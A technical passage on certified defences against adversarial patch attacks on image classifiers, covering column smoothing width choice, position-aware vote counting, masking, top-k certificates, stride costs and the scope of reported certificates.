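| ResNet-50 | 37 | 57.8% | 23.1% | 19.0% | 16.1% |
| ViT-T | 19 | 52.3% | 27.3% | 22.9% | 19.9% |
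| ViT-T | 25 | 53.7% | 26.9% | 22.8% | 19.7% |
| ViT-T | 37 | 55.6% | 25.5% | 21.7% | 18.8% |

Each of the six networks has the same best width at every patch size, except that widths 19 and 25 tie for ViT-S at the smallest patch. The best width is 25 for ViT-B and ResNet-50 and 19 for ViT-T. Larger patches don't hurt the widest strips more, since the gap between widths 25 and 37 is smaller for 39-pixel patches than for 23-pixel patches in all six networks. These results support Levine and Feizi, although the comparison covers only three widths and most of the gaps are about a point or less.

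Xiang and colleagues found a small shift in the expected direction when they compared three BagNets on ImageNette, using PatchGuard's masking instead of a vote. Each local prediction in a BagNet depends on a small square of the image, and the squares in these three networks were 9, 17 and 33 pixels wide. The 17-pixel network had the highest certified accuracy at all three patch sizes. Its lead over the 33-pixel network grew from 0.1 points for patches covering 1% of the pixels to 0.7 at 2% and 0.9 at 3%, so the 33-pixel network would probably have been more accurate against a patch much smaller than 1%.

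The claim fails for patches near the largest size that can be certified. Width 37 can't certify any ImageNet image against an 80-pixel patch, but width 19 can. Against a 96-pixel patch, the largest width that can certify more than one class is 16. The 2025 experiments tested patches up to 112 pixels but used only width 19, so they don't show which width is best at these sizes.

The same experiments show the risk of reusing a width chosen for another dataset. The CIFAR-100 test reused width 19 from Salman and colleagues' ImageNet tests, with the 32 × 32 images enlarged to 224 × 224. A strip of 19 enlarged pixels covers less than 3 original ones, which is narrower than the best width on CIFAR-10. The classifier had 72.7% clean accuracy and certified 40.7% of images against 35 × 35 patches, equivalent to 5 × 5 in the original images. A wider strip might have improved both figures.

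### Picking a width

These results suggest the following procedure for column smoothing.

1. Fix m first. It is the side of the smallest square that contains the largest patch to be withstood, measured in pixels of the image that the classifier receives. If a sticker is a fifth as wide as a road sign, and the sign fills half the width of a 32-pixel image, the sticker is 3.2 pixels wide and m is 4. A tilted sticker needs a larger square.
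2. List the widths for which m + s is at most half the image width. Widths close to this limit require nearly unanimous votes and are rarely worth training.
3. Train a base classifier for each width on the list. On ImageNet, one transformer trained at width 19 can serve for several widths, but on small images each width needs its own network.
4. Run every strip of the validation images once per width. Choose the vote threshold for each width, then record clean accuracy and certified accuracy at m.
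5. Discard every width that another width beats on both measures.
6. Decide how low clean accuracy may go, and take the width with the highest certified accuracy among those that stay above that floor.

For 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10 at θ = 0.3, the fifth step removes widths 1 to 3, which do worse than width 4, and width 5, which does worse than width 6. The sixth step then gives width 8 (52.90% certified) if clean accuracy must be at least 90%, or width 6 (56.26% certified) if 87% is enough. Going from width 4 to width 6 is a particularly good trade because it gains 193 correct labels on the 5,000 clean images and loses 91 certificates.

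The choice is easier on ImageNet, where widening the strip from 19 to 37 raises ViT-B's clean accuracy by 3.9 points and lowers its certified accuracy against 32-pixel patches by only 0.1 points.

A defender who can estimate how often attacks occur can put a price on the trade. If a share q of the images carry a patch, and attackers don't select images by whether they hold a certificate, the classifier is guaranteed to be right on at least

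(1 − q) · clean accuracy + q · certified accuracy

of them on average. The table gives the width that maximises this figure on CIFAR-10. Width 7 is also best in a tiny range around 45%.

| Share of images attacked | Best width | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 12% | 11 | 92.26% | 45.12% |
| 12% to 21% | 10 | 91.74% | 49.00% |
| 21% to 45% | 8 | 90.68% | 52.90% |
| 45% to 68% | 6 | 87.90% | 56.26% |
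| above 68% | 4 | 84.04% | 58.08% |

Width 4 has the highest certified accuracy and is the width researchers usually report, but it is the best choice only if attackers tamper with more than two thirds of the images. When attacks are very rare, using no defence scores best under the formula. Xiang and colleagues measured 97.0% clean accuracy for an undefended ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. Even if every attack on that network succeeded, it would score higher than the width 11 classifier as long as fewer than about one image in ten carried a patch. The comparison is rough because the column classifiers use a smaller network.

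An average is the wrong measure, however, when attackers can choose when to attack. Someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign needs to succeed only once, and a mistake there does far more harm than a mislabelled photograph. A defender then has good reason to keep the width at 4 to 6, near where certified accuracy peaks, and accept the lower clean accuracy.

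## Using the position of each vote to certify more images

The 2Δ rule uses only vote totals, so it has to assume that all Δ strips the patch touches had voted for the winner. On many images, no patch position is that damaging. The classifier already has every strip's vote in order, so a defender can check each patch position and count the votes at risk without running the network again.

### Counting the votes at each patch position

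A 5 × 5 patch has 28 horizontal positions in a CIFAR-10 image, and its vertical position makes no difference to column smoothing. For a patch position P, let u_c(P) be the number of votes that class c gets from strips the patch does not touch. The attacker can't change these votes. At worst, all Δ touched strips vote for one rival, so the winner c ends with u_c(P) votes and the rival c′ with u_c′(P) + Δ. The position-aware count issues a certificate if, for every position P and every rival c′,

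u_c(P) ≥ u_c′(P) + Δ + [c > c′],

where the bracket is the usual tie term. Block smoothing uses the same condition, with 28 × 28 = 784 patch positions.

Xiang and colleagues illustrate the difference with eleven votes in a row, where C is a vote for the correct class and W a vote for a wrong one:

C C W C C W C C W C C

The patch can change any three neighbouring votes, so Δ = 3. The correct class C leads the wrong class W by 8 votes to 3. This lead of 5 is less than 2Δ = 6, so the image can't be certified under the 2Δ rule. But any three neighbours in this row contain two votes for C and one for W. Wherever the patch goes, 6 votes for C and 2 for W remain, and the attacker's three votes bring W to 5. C still wins 6 to 5, so the image can be certified.

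The example depends on the row having two ends. If the strips wrapped around, a patch could touch the last two votes and the first, which are all C. The correct class would then keep 5 votes and the wrong class could reach 6, so the image would lose its certificate, which must hold for every patch position.

The condition can also be written in terms of the lead. Let a_c(P) be the number of touched strips that voted for c, so that u_c(P) = n_c − a_c(P). The condition becomes

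n_c − n_c′ ≥ Δ + a_c(P) − a_c′(P) + [c > c′].

A touched strip can therefore cut the lead by two votes if it voted for the winner, by one if it abstained or voted for a third class, and by none if it had already voted for the rival. In the example, every position needs a lead of 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, and the correct class has a lead of 5.

The position-aware count certifies every image that the 2Δ rule certifies. At most Δ touched strips voted for the winner, and at least zero voted for the rival, so the right-hand side is never more than 2Δ + [c > c′]. A lead that satisfies the 2Δ rule is therefore large enough at every position. The example shows that the position-aware count can also certify images that the 2Δ rule does not.

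The gain from the position-aware count depends on how the votes are arranged. The last image in the earlier table of close votes had 20 of its 32 votes for the winner and missed the 2Δ rule by one vote. The position-aware count rejects it only if some patch touches eight strips that all voted for the winner. If the 12 other strips are spread out, the image passes. If they sit together, for example over a stretch of sky, the winner's 20 votes form an unbroken run and the image fails. Long runs should be common in photographs, because neighbouring strips of width 4 share three of their four columns and so probably tend to vote alike.

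With the position-aware count, *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* reports certified accuracies on ImageNet of 46.1%, 41.0% and 37.0% against patches of 23, 32 and 39 pixels, using a ViT-B and columns 19 pixels wide. These are 2.3 to 2.7 points higher than Salman and colleagues' results with the same architecture and column width but the 2Δ rule. The newer network also had one point more clean accuracy, so the position-aware count probably adds about two points.

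### Why the count can't be tightened

No valid check that uses only the votes and assumes nothing about the base classifier can certify more images than the position-aware count. Suppose the count fails at position P against rival c′. An attacker can change every pixel under the patch, so each touched strip of the attacked image is a new input to the base classifier, and the original votes don't limit how it classifies new inputs. Some network therefore casts the same votes on the original image but votes for c′ on every touched strip of the attacked one, which makes c′ win. A check that uses only the votes gives the same result for this network as for a safer one with the same votes, so it must withhold the certificate from both.

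A real network may well be safer than its certificate shows. Against 32-pixel patches on ImageNet, the outermost of the 50 touched strips each contain only one tampered column out of 19, and a transformer might label them correctly whatever the attacker puts there. Proving that would mean tracing the patch's influence through the layers, which smoothing is meant to avoid. Without that analysis, certifying more images requires combining the votes differently or accepting a weaker guarantee.

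### Masking the most suspicious votes

PatchGuard removes the most suspicious group of neighbouring votes from each class's total before comparing the classes. It can be applied to column smoothing.

1. For each class, slide a window of Δ neighbouring strips along the image and find the position where that class has the most votes.
2. Remove the votes in that window from the class's total.
3. Return the class with the highest remaining total.

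Suppose a rival has t votes outside the strips that a patch touches, and the attacker gives it e votes inside them. The touched strips fit inside one of the windows that the defence considers, so the window it removes holds at least e of the rival's votes. This leaves the rival with at most t votes, the number it had without the attacker's help.

The winner pays for this protection. It loses its touched votes to the attacker, and then the defence removes its densest remaining window, which holds D votes. The check therefore requires

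u_c(P) − D ≥ u_c′(P) + [c > c′]

at every position. D can't exceed Δ, so masking certifies every image that the position-aware count certifies for the plain vote. It certifies more when the winner's remaining votes contain no unbroken run of Δ. In the example with eleven votes, the plain vote leaves the correct class ahead by 6 to 5, and masking leaves it ahead by at least 4 to 2. This doesn't contradict the argument that the count can't be tightened, because the masked classifier is a different classifier and can give different answers. PatchGuard's published check omits the tie term, which matters little for fractional scores but could certify a losing tie if each strip casts a whole vote.

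Xiang and colleagues compared masking with plain column smoothing under the 2Δ rule, using columns of width 4 on CIFAR-10 and width 25 on ImageNet. The 5 × 5 patch covers 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image.

| Images | Patch | Plain, clean | Plain, certified | Masked, clean | Masked, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 × 2 (0.4% of pixels) | 83.9% | 68.9% | 84.7% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 × 5 (2.4%) | 83.9% | 56.2% | 84.6% | 57.7% |
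| ImageNet | 1% | 44.4% | 17.7% | 44.1% | 19.7% |
| ImageNet | 2% | 44.4% | 14.0% | 43.6% | 15.7% |
| ImageNet | 3% | 44.4% | 11.2% | 43.0% | 12.5% |

The improvements are consistent but small, and masking is only part of the cause. In these tests, each strip contributed its softmax score for every class instead of a whole vote. Masking whole votes on CIFAR-10 gave 56.8% certified accuracy against 5 × 5 patches, so 0.9 points of the 1.5-point gain came from using the scores. PatchGuard's better-known ImageNet result, 26.0% certified accuracy against patches covering 2% of the image, comes from its BagNet version. That network trains with the mask in place. Column smoothing can't do this because it trains the network on only one strip of each image at a time.

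Other groups have had mixed results with masking. When Zhou and colleagues reran the comparison on CIFAR-10, masking only raised certified accuracy against 5 × 5 patches from 57.1% to 57.2%. It helped row smoothing but not column smoothing. On ImageNet with a ViT-B, *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* reports a gain of 2.0 to 3.0 points over the position-aware count, with a loss of 0.9 to 1.8 points of clean accuracy.

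Masking also requires guessing the patch size in advance, whereas a plain vote is the same for every patch size. If the real patch is larger than the mask assumes, some of the attacker's votes can survive and the proof no longer applies. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* repeats other researchers' criticism that the guarantee is "brittle", and adds that the right size is hard to determine.

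Xiang and colleagues say that using a wide mask to be safe does little harm, which is fair for ImageNette, but on CIFAR-10 it reduced the share of images certified much more. With their BagNet version on ImageNette, a mask sized for patches of 4.5% of the pixels certified 86.0% of images against 1% patches, compared with 89.0% for a mask of the right size. On CIFAR-10, a mask sized for 8 × 8 patches certified 52.8% of images against 2 × 2 patches, compared with 63.8% for the right mask.

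### Row, column and block voters together

Zhou and colleagues use position differently in MajorCert, their majority vote among a row, a column and a block classifier. The simple certificate described earlier requires two of the three to pass the 2Δ rule for the same label. It assumes that the attacker could control any classifier that fails the rule, wherever the patch is placed.

The finer check takes one patch position at a time. For each classifier, it collects the rival labels that the position-aware count cannot rule out, along with the classifier's own unattacked answer. Whatever the attacker paints at that position, the classifier must return a label from this set. The check then takes the majority vote for every combination of one label per classifier. If every combination gives the original majority answer, no patch at that position can succeed. The image is certified if this holds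 at all positions.

Suppose the answer is "ship", and with a patch in one corner the columns can return only {ship}, the rows {ship, airplane} and the blocks {ship, truck}. "Ship" has a majority in three of the four combinations. The fourth is a three-way tie between ship, airplane and truck. The tie goes to the class with the smallest index, which in CIFAR-10 is "airplane", so the check fails. If the rows could also return only {ship}, the check would pass whatever the blocks returned.

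With three classifiers, the check therefore requires that, at each position, a patch can't change the votes of two classifiers that chose the answer, except when a three-way tie would be broken in the answer's favour. The two classifiers can differ between positions. A patch near the left edge may affect many of the columns' winning votes and few of the rows', while a patch near the top may do the opposite. The simple certificate can't use this, because it needs the same two classifiers to be safe against patches at every position.

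On CIFAR-10 with 5 × 5 patches, MajorCert has a clean accuracy of 88.1%, almost 4 points higher than plain smoothing. Its certified accuracy is 57.8%, only 0.7 points higher, or 70 more of the 10,000 test images. Levine and Feizi's original column classifier certifies almost as many images with far fewer runs of the network. Against 2 × 2 patches, MajorCert certifies 71.1% of images, compared with 69.6% for plain smoothing.

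The paper advertises an "11x" improvement in certified accuracy. This is the ratio of MajorCert's gain over plain smoothing (1.1 points) to PatchGuard's (0.1 points), each averaged over the two patch sizes. PatchGuard's gain is equivalent to about 10 images in 10,000, so the ratio would change a great deal if PatchGuard had certified a few more.

*CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea of checking several classifiers at the same position to detecting attacks. It pairs two certified defences and returns the label of the first. For each patch position, it checks whether one patch could push both defences to the same wrong label. If no position allows this, any attack that changes the returned label also makes the two defences disagree, so the system can issue a warning.

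### Certifying that the right answer stays in the top k

A shopping app that identifies products from photographs may list five candidates, and a patch does limited harm if the right one stays on the list. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* presents CostCert, which certifies that the true label stays among the k classes with the most votes. The guarantee for k = 5 is weaker than the usual guarantee for k = 1, so certified accuracies for different k are not comparable.

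The position-aware count extends to top-k lists. The true label stays in the top k if, at every patch position, fewer than k rivals could tie or beat it when each is given all Δ touched votes. This test is correct but conservative, because it gives the same Δ votes to every rival. On ImageNet, with a thousand classes, it treats the attacker as having 999Δ votes.

CostCert counts each of the attacker's votes once. To push the true label out of the top k, the attacker must bring k rivals level with it or above it. CostCert takes the k rivals with the most untouched votes and adds up how many votes each needs to draw level:

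cost = sum over the k strongest rivals y of max(0, u_c(P) − u_y(P)).

If the cost exceeds Δ at every patch position, the attacker can't afford it and the label stays in the top k.

The paper's worked example has Δ = 3 and 17 strips, with 9 votes for "panda", 4 for "dog" and 4 for "cat". Suppose a patch touches three strips that voted for "panda", leaving untouched votes of 6, 4 and 4. The pairwise method considers each rival separately and gives each one 4 + 3 = 7 votes. Both beat 6, so it places "panda" third in the worst case, which guarantees nothing when there are only three classes. But the attacker controls only three votes in total, and raising both rivals to 6 takes 2 + 2 = 4, so "panda" stays in the top two. It could still lose first place, because bringing "dog" level takes only 2 votes.

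When k = 1, the attacker has to get only one rival class past the true one, so CostCert gives the same results as the position-aware count. It does better from k = 2 onward. The next table gives the paper's results on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using a ViT-B and columns of width 19. Patches of 23, 32 and 39 pixels cover 1%, 2% and 3% of the image. Clean accuracy is the share of images with the right label in the top k. For masking, it falls as the patch size grows.

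| k | Method | Clean | 23 pixels | 32 pixels | 39 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Position-aware count, CostCert | 70.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 37.0% |
| 1 | PatchGuard's masking | 69.4% to 68.5% | 48.1% | 43.5% | 40.0% |
| 2 | Position-aware count | 80.2% | 53.1% | 47.2% | 42.8% |
| 2 | PatchGuard's masking | 79.0% to 77.8% | 57.2% | 52.5% | 48.7% |
| 2 | CostCert | 80.2% | 57.2% | 52.8% | 49.5% |
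| 5 | Position-aware count | 87.7% | 58.5% | 52.1% | 47.2% |
| 5 | PatchGuard's masking | 86.0% to 84.4% | 66.5% | 62.2% | 58.3% |
| 5 | CostCert | 87.7% | 69.6% | 66.4% | 64.0% |

At k = 1, masking is better if the defender knows the patch size and can accept losing a point or two of clean accuracy. At k = 5, CostCert is ahead on both measures, and its lead over the pairwise count grows from 11.1 points at 23 pixels to 16.8 at 39. The certificates need no extra runs of the network, and analyzing the whole validation set took 1,048 seconds.

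The difference is clearest for large patches. If the true label has Δ or fewer untouched votes at some patch position, the pairwise count cannot rule out any of the 999 other classes, because even a class with no votes could tie by receiving every touched vote. The smallest k that the method can certify is then 1,000, which guarantees nothing because it includes every class. In the paper's tests, this happened for at least half the images once patches reached 48 pixels with the pairwise method and 80 pixels with masking.

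Against 96-pixel patches, both methods fail even on images with a unanimous vote, where the patch leaves the right label 110 untouched votes. The patch touches 114 strips, enough for an attacker to raise another label from zero to 110 votes, so no method that relies on the plain vote can guarantee that the right label comes first. Raising two other labels to 110 would take 220 votes, so CostCert can still certify that the right label stays in the top two (k = 2). Across ImageNet, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB (a set of German road signs), it certified between 29.9% and 57.3% of images against 96-pixel patches, with k set to 5 or 10.

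For one photograph of a marmot, the smallest k that each method can certify grows with patch size. All three methods certify k = 1 against a 16-pixel patch. Against a 48-pixel patch, CostCert certifies k = 4, masking certifies k = 7, and the pairwise count certifies only k = 1,000. Against an 80-pixel patch, CostCert certifies k = 11, and the other two methods certify only k = 1,000.

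## The cost of running every ablation, and strides that reduce it

The position-aware count, masking and CostCert add almost nothing to the running time because they work on votes already computed. Computing those votes takes most of the time, since the network must run on every ablation of an image, while an undefended classifier runs its network only once per image.

### Forward passes and measured times

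A forward pass is one run of the network on one input, so the number of passes per image equals the number of ablations. Levine and Feizi timed their best settings on Nvidia 2080 Ti graphics cards.

| Images | Passes, columns | Passes, blocks | GPU-seconds per image, columns | GPU-seconds per image, blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 28 × 28 | 28 | 784 | 0.0013 | 0.0096 |
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 0.0062 | 0.17 |
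| ImageNet, 299 × 299 | 299 | 89,401 | 2.49 | not tested |

Sampled smoothing takes 10,000 to 100,000 passes per image. At the speed measured for CIFAR-10 columns, about 0.19 milliseconds per strip, 11,000 random samples would take about 2 seconds per image, compared with 6 milliseconds for running every column. But running all 50,176 blocks of a 224 × 224 image takes more than four times as many passes as drawing 11,000 samples. Enumeration therefore saves time only with columns, or with blocks on small images.

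An ImageNet photograph needs only nine times as many passes as a CIFAR-10 image but takes 400 times as long, because each pass handles 87 times as many pixels and uses a larger network. At 2.49 GPU-seconds per image, the 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take one GPU about 35 hours, which may be why Levine and Feizi used only 2,000 of them. The strips are independent, so they can be split across GPUs. Four GPUs cut the time to 0.62 seconds per image, though the total work stayed the same.

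PatchGuard also reports that column smoothing took 387.9 milliseconds per ImageNette image, compared with 11.8 for an undefended ResNet-50. That is only 33 times as long, although column smoothing classifies 299 strips per image, probably because the base classifier received each 25 × 299 strip without the blank remainder of the image. All 299 strips together contain as many pixels as 25 whole images.

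### Skipping the hidden pixels

A convolutional network normally processes the blank part of an ablation like any other part. On an Nvidia A100 card, Salman and colleagues measured 149.5 seconds for 1,024 images with a column-smoothed ResNet-50, whether the strips were 19, 25 or 37 pixels wide. The undefended ResNet-50 took 0.67 seconds, so smoothing took about 224 times as long, which matches the 224 ablations it runs per image.

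A vision transformer can skip the blank tiles. It divides a 224 × 224 image into 14 × 14 = 196 tiles of 16 × 16 pixels and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the tile's position. Salman and colleagues discard every token whose tile is completely hidden. A strip 19 pixels wide usually overlaps two of the 14 columns of tiles, which leaves 28 tokens. Computation in the attention layers, which compare tokens with one another, grows with the square of the number of tokens. The fully connected layers account for most of the computation here, and theirs grows in proportion to the number of tokens, so each pass takes roughly a seventh as much computation as a pass on the whole image. Accuracy barely changes, because the discarded tokens held no image content and the remaining ones keep their positions. Running all 224 strips should then take about as much computation as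 running 224 × 2/14 = 32 whole images. For ViT-B, the measured time was 31.5 seconds with smoothing and 0.95 without, a ratio of 33.

### Starting a strip only every t pixels

The defender can also run fewer strips. With a stride of t, strips start only at columns 0, t, 2t and so on, which leaves ⌈w/t⌉ of them. With fewer votes, the winning class can't build as large a lead, but the patch also touches fewer strips, so the share of strips it touches stays roughly the same.

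As before, a patch touches the strips that start within a certain run of m + s − 1 neighbouring columns. If the starts are evenly spaced, any t neighbouring columns contain exactly one of them. The run can therefore contain at most

Δ = ⌈(m + s − 1)/t⌉

starts, and some patch position usually reaches this number. For blocks, with the same stride in both directions, the count is the square of this.

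Salman and colleagues misprint this formula, putting the stride where the retained width belongs. Their results fit the corrected version. With strips 19 pixels wide and a stride of 10, each of their six networks has the same certified accuracy against 23-pixel patches as against 32-pixel patches. The corrected formula gives Δ = 5 for both sizes, while the misprinted one gives 4 for the smaller patch and 5 for the larger.

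### Strips that wrap around the edge

The derivation assumes that the starts are evenly spaced. If strips wrap around the image, the spacing is even only when t divides w. With w = 224 and t = 10, the 23 strips start at columns 0, 10, and so on up to 220, and the gap from column 220 around to column 0 is only 4 columns.

For a 32 × 32 patch and strips 19 pixels wide, the formula gives ⌈50/10⌉ = 5 touched strips. The next table shows a direct count.

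| Leftmost column of the patch | Starts of the strips it touches | Number touched |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 210, 220, 0, 10, 20, 30 | 6 |
| 5 | 220, 0, 10, 20, 30 | 5 |
| 14 | 220, 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 | 6 |
| 100 | 90, 100, 110, 120, 130 | 5 |
| 192 | 180, 190, 200, 210, 220 | 5 |

The patch touches six strips at 11 of its 193 possible horizontal positions, all near the left edge, so Δ is 6.

Using 5 instead can produce a false certificate. Suppose 17 strips vote for "ship" and 6 for "airplane". The lead of 11 exceeds 2 × 5 = 10, so the image passes the check. But if the six strips touched by a patch at the left edge all voted for "ship", an attacker can change all six votes to "airplane", which then wins 12 to 11.

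When the last strip wraps around and t does not divide w, the formula is one too low whenever the remainder of (m + s − 2)/t is at least as large as the remainder of w/t. In the example, these remainders are 9 and 4. Checking only a patch at the left edge can miss this error. With a stride of 5, a patch at column 0 touches 10 strips, as the formula predicts, but a patch at column 4 touches 11.

The safest approach is to count directly:

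1. List the columns that each strip keeps, including any that wrap around.
2. For every patch position from 0 to w − m, count the strips that keep at least one of the patch's columns.
3. Use the largest count as Δ.

For the example this takes 193 × 23 = 4,439 comparisons, which a computer finishes almost instantly, and the defender needs to do it only once for each choice of width, stride and patch size. For blocks, the defender does the same for rows and multiplies the two largest counts. The position-aware count can also use the number of strips touched at each position in place of Δ. In the example, the defender then has to allow for a sixth strip at only 11 positions.

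Leaving out the strips that wrap also makes the formula valid, because the remaining starts are evenly spaced and no strip crosses the edge. In the example, this removes the strips starting at 210 and 220, so the patch touches 5 of the remaining 21. The classifier then never sees the image's five rightmost columns.

### Choosing a stride

The simplest remedy is a stride that divides the image width. The next table compares strides for the same image, patch and strip width.

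| Stride | Strips | Δ by the formula | Δ by direct count | Touched share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224 | 50 | 50 | 22.3% |
| 5 | 45 | 10 | 11 | 24.4% |
| 7 | 32 | 8 | 8 | 25.0% |
| 8 | 28 | 7 | 7 | 25.0% |
| 10 | 23 | 5 | 6 | 26.1% |
| 14 | 16 | 4 | 4 | 25.0% |
| 16 | 14 | 4 | 4 | 28.6% |

A stride of 14 needs fewer passes than a stride of 10 and also has a smaller touched share. Most of the differences in touched share between strides come from rounding up. Salman and colleagues found that certified accuracy can rise or fall as the stride grows, plausibly because of this rounding.

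A defender can widen the strips until m + s − 1 is a multiple of t without increasing Δ. At strides 7, 8 and 14, strips 25 pixels wide have the same Δ as strips 19 pixels wide, because 32 + 19 − 1 = 50 rounds up to 56 at each stride, and 32 + 25 − 1 is exactly 56. The base classifier sees six more columns, and the required lead doesn't change. At width 25, the patch touches 25% of the strips at all three strides, the same share as when every strip is run.

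Larger strides leave fewer strips to vote. With 16 strips, each vote is more than 6% of the total, so one misclassified strip can decide whether an image is certified. If the stride t is larger than the strip width s, some columns of the image appear in no strip.

### Speed and accuracy with strides

Salman and colleagues reported that striding made inference five or ten times faster with little loss of accuracy. The next table gives their ViT-B results against 32 × 32 patches. The last column corrects the certified accuracy for the direct count, assuming the strips wrap around as the paper describes.

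| Width | Stride | Seconds per 1,024 images | Clean | Certified, reported | Δ, formula and direct count | Certified, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1 | 31.5 | 69.3% | 38.3% | 50, 50 | 38.3% |
| 19 | 5 | 6.3 | 69.0% | 37.7% | 10, 11 | 32.0% to 37.7% |
| 19 | 10 | 3.2 | 68.3% | 36.9% | 5, 6 | 31.4% |
| 37 | 1 | 58.7 | 73.2% | 38.2% | 68, 68 | 38.2% |
| 37 | 5 | 11.8 | 73.1% | 36.4% | 14, 14 | 36.4% |
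| 37 | 10 | 5.9 | 72.6% | 36.1% | 7, 8 | 30.8% |

The correction needs no new experiment, because under the 2Δ rule the patch size affects certified accuracy only through Δ. The figures reported for 39-pixel patches at stride 10 used Δ = 6 at width 19 and Δ = 8 at width 37. These are the correct values for 32-pixel patches, so the same figures apply to them. On this reading, a stride of 10 lowers certified accuracy by about 7 points, not one or two. The position-aware count might recover much of the loss, since few patch positions touch the extra strip. The result for width 37 and stride 5 needs no correction. A fivefold speed-up there lowers certified accuracy by 1.8 points.

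The strided times were probably calculated rather than measured, because each is the time for all 224 strips divided by the stride, and even the error margins shrink by the same factor. The true saving is slightly smaller, because a stride of 10 leaves 23 strips, not 22.4.

The paper describes smoothed transformers as "only 2-5x slower" than a regular ResNet, based on comparing ViT-S and ViT-B at stride 10 with an undefended ResNet-50. Smoothing makes ViT-S about 3.5 times slower and ViT-B about 3.3 times slower than the same models without it. By either comparison, the slowdown is far smaller than the factor of 224 for a column-smoothed ResNet-50.

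The speed claims for blocks are less reliable. Salman and colleagues write that ViT-S with blocks of side 75 and a stride of 10 is only 2.8 times slower than an undefended ResNet-50. Their timings give that ratio only for about 22 blocks per image, but a stride of 10 in both directions leaves 23 × 23 = 529 blocks, which raises the ratio to about 65. They also found that a stride of 18 certified about as many images as running every block. This stride doesn't divide 224 either, so the formula gives 36 touched blocks out of 169, while a direct count gives 49.

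Xiang and colleagues later measured slower timings in their PatchCURE tests. They ran the defences on one Nvidia A4000 card, four images at a time, and included data-loading time, which Salman and colleagues had left out.

| Classifier on ImageNet | Images per second |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 295.5 |
| ResNet-50, column smoothing | 1.5 |
| ViT-B, undefended | 191.7 |
| Smoothed vision transformer, most robust version | 0.8 |
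| Smoothed vision transformer, fastest version | 20.5 |
| PatchCURE, fastest version | 189.9 |

The most robust smoothed transformer was 240 times slower than the undefended ViT-B, about as long as 224 full passes would take. The test therefore seems to have gained no speed from skipping hidden tokens, either because the batches were small or because it didn't skip them. The fastest version was about nine times slower than the undefended network.

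PatchCURE avoids the repeated passes. In its fastest version, the transformer's attention layers compare only tiles within the same group, and each group is two columns of tiles (32 pixels) wide. One pass therefore produces separate features for every group, and a masking step combines them into an answer. This version is almost as fast as an undefended ViT-B and certifies more images than the smoothed transformers in the same comparison.

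## Checking what a reported certificate covers

A result such as 57.58% certified accuracy against 5 × 5 patches on CIFAR-10 is a proof that applies to specific changes to specific images. Before relying on it, a defender has to check which changes the proof covers, whether the certified answers are right, and how the test images compare with those the classifier will receive.

### Shape and number of patches

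The margin theorem uses only one fact about the patch, the number of ablations it touches. A certificate issued for a count of Δ therefore holds for any region that touches at most Δ ablations, whatever its shape.

For column smoothing, only the width of the region matters, so a 5 × 5 certificate also covers a full-height stripe 5 pixels wide. A patch 9 pixels wide and 1 pixel high has only 9 pixels, but when the strips are 4 pixels wide, it touches 12 strips, while a 5 × 5 patch touches 8. The winner then needs a lead of 24 votes instead of 16. The image that had 25 votes for "ship" and 5 for "airplane" has a lead of 20, so it is certified against the 5 × 5 patch but not the flat one.

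With blocks of side s, a patch of a × b pixels touches (a + s − 1)(b + s − 1) blocks. When s = 12, a 5 × 5 patch touches 256 blocks and the flat patch touches 240, so the 5 × 5 certificate also covers the flat patch. By the same count, it covers patches of 10 × 1, 8 × 2, 7 × 3 and 6 × 4 pixels, in either orientation.

Two patches can touch up to twice as many ablations as one. If R = m + s − 1, two m × m squares whose positions differ by dx columns and dy rows touch

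2R − max(0, R − dx) columns, or 2R² − max(0, R − dx) · max(0, R − dy) blocks,

as long as neither count wraps around the edge. The subtracted term is the number of ablations that touch both squares. A defender who doesn't know where the two patches will be must assume that it is zero and use 2R or 2R².

The table applies these counts to a certificate for one 5 × 5 patch on CIFAR-10.

| Changed region, width × height | Strips of width 4 touched | Covered (at most 8) | Blocks of side 12 touched | Covered (at most 256) |
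|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 8 | yes | 256 | yes |
| 9 × 1 | 12 | no | 240 | yes |
| 1 × 9 | 4 | yes | 240 | yes |
| 5 × 32 | 8 | yes | 512 | no |
| Two 5 × 5 squares, far apart | 16 | no | 512 | no |
| Two 5 × 5 squares, one above the other and 16 rows apart | 8 | yes | 512 | no |

Certifying against two 5 × 5 patches anywhere in the image requires a lead of 32 votes with strips of width 4. Only a unanimous vote for the first class in the numbering meets this requirement. Narrower strips reduce the required lead to 24 votes at width 2 and 20 at width 1.

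On a 224-pixel ImageNet image with strips 19 pixels wide, one 23-pixel patch touches 41 strips. Two touch 82, as many as a single patch 64 pixels wide. Three touch 123, more than half of the total, so no image can be certified against three patches at arbitrary positions.

### Position and size

Levine and Feizi's theorems cover an m × m square at any position, so the defender doesn't need to know where the attacker will put the patch. *Filtered-ViT* correctly says that the guarantees of column and block smoothing depend on assumptions about patch size that do not always hold in practice, but it is wrong to say the same of placement.

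The objection also mentions artifacts spread over several regions. The guarantee does not cover these, but the reason is their number and combined extent, which a defender can check with the counts above.

The tests in *Filtered-ViT* use fixed positions, with up to four patches in the corners of the image. This arrangement is easy for column smoothing because the two patches on each side share the same columns, and wrapping makes the left and right edges neighbours. With strips 19 pixels wide, four 23-pixel patches in the corners touch only 23 + 23 + 18 = 64 of the 224 strips, while four patches spread across the width touch 164.

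The certificate assumes a bound on patch size, and an attacker who slightly exceeds that bound can get a wrong label certified. Suppose a CIFAR-10 image has 16 votes for the right class, 15 for a wrong one and one abstention. A patch 6 pixels wide touches nine strips of width 4. If all nine had voted for the right class and now vote for the wrong one, the wrong class wins 24 to 7. Its lead of 17 passes the test for 5 × 5 patches, so the attacked image is certified for the wrong label, although the original image had no certificate.

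A sticker's width in pixels roughly doubles when the camera's distance to it halves, so a classifier on a moving car that can withstand a sticker at 40 metres may not withstand it at 20. Someone using a camera should therefore leave a margin when choosing the patch width m.
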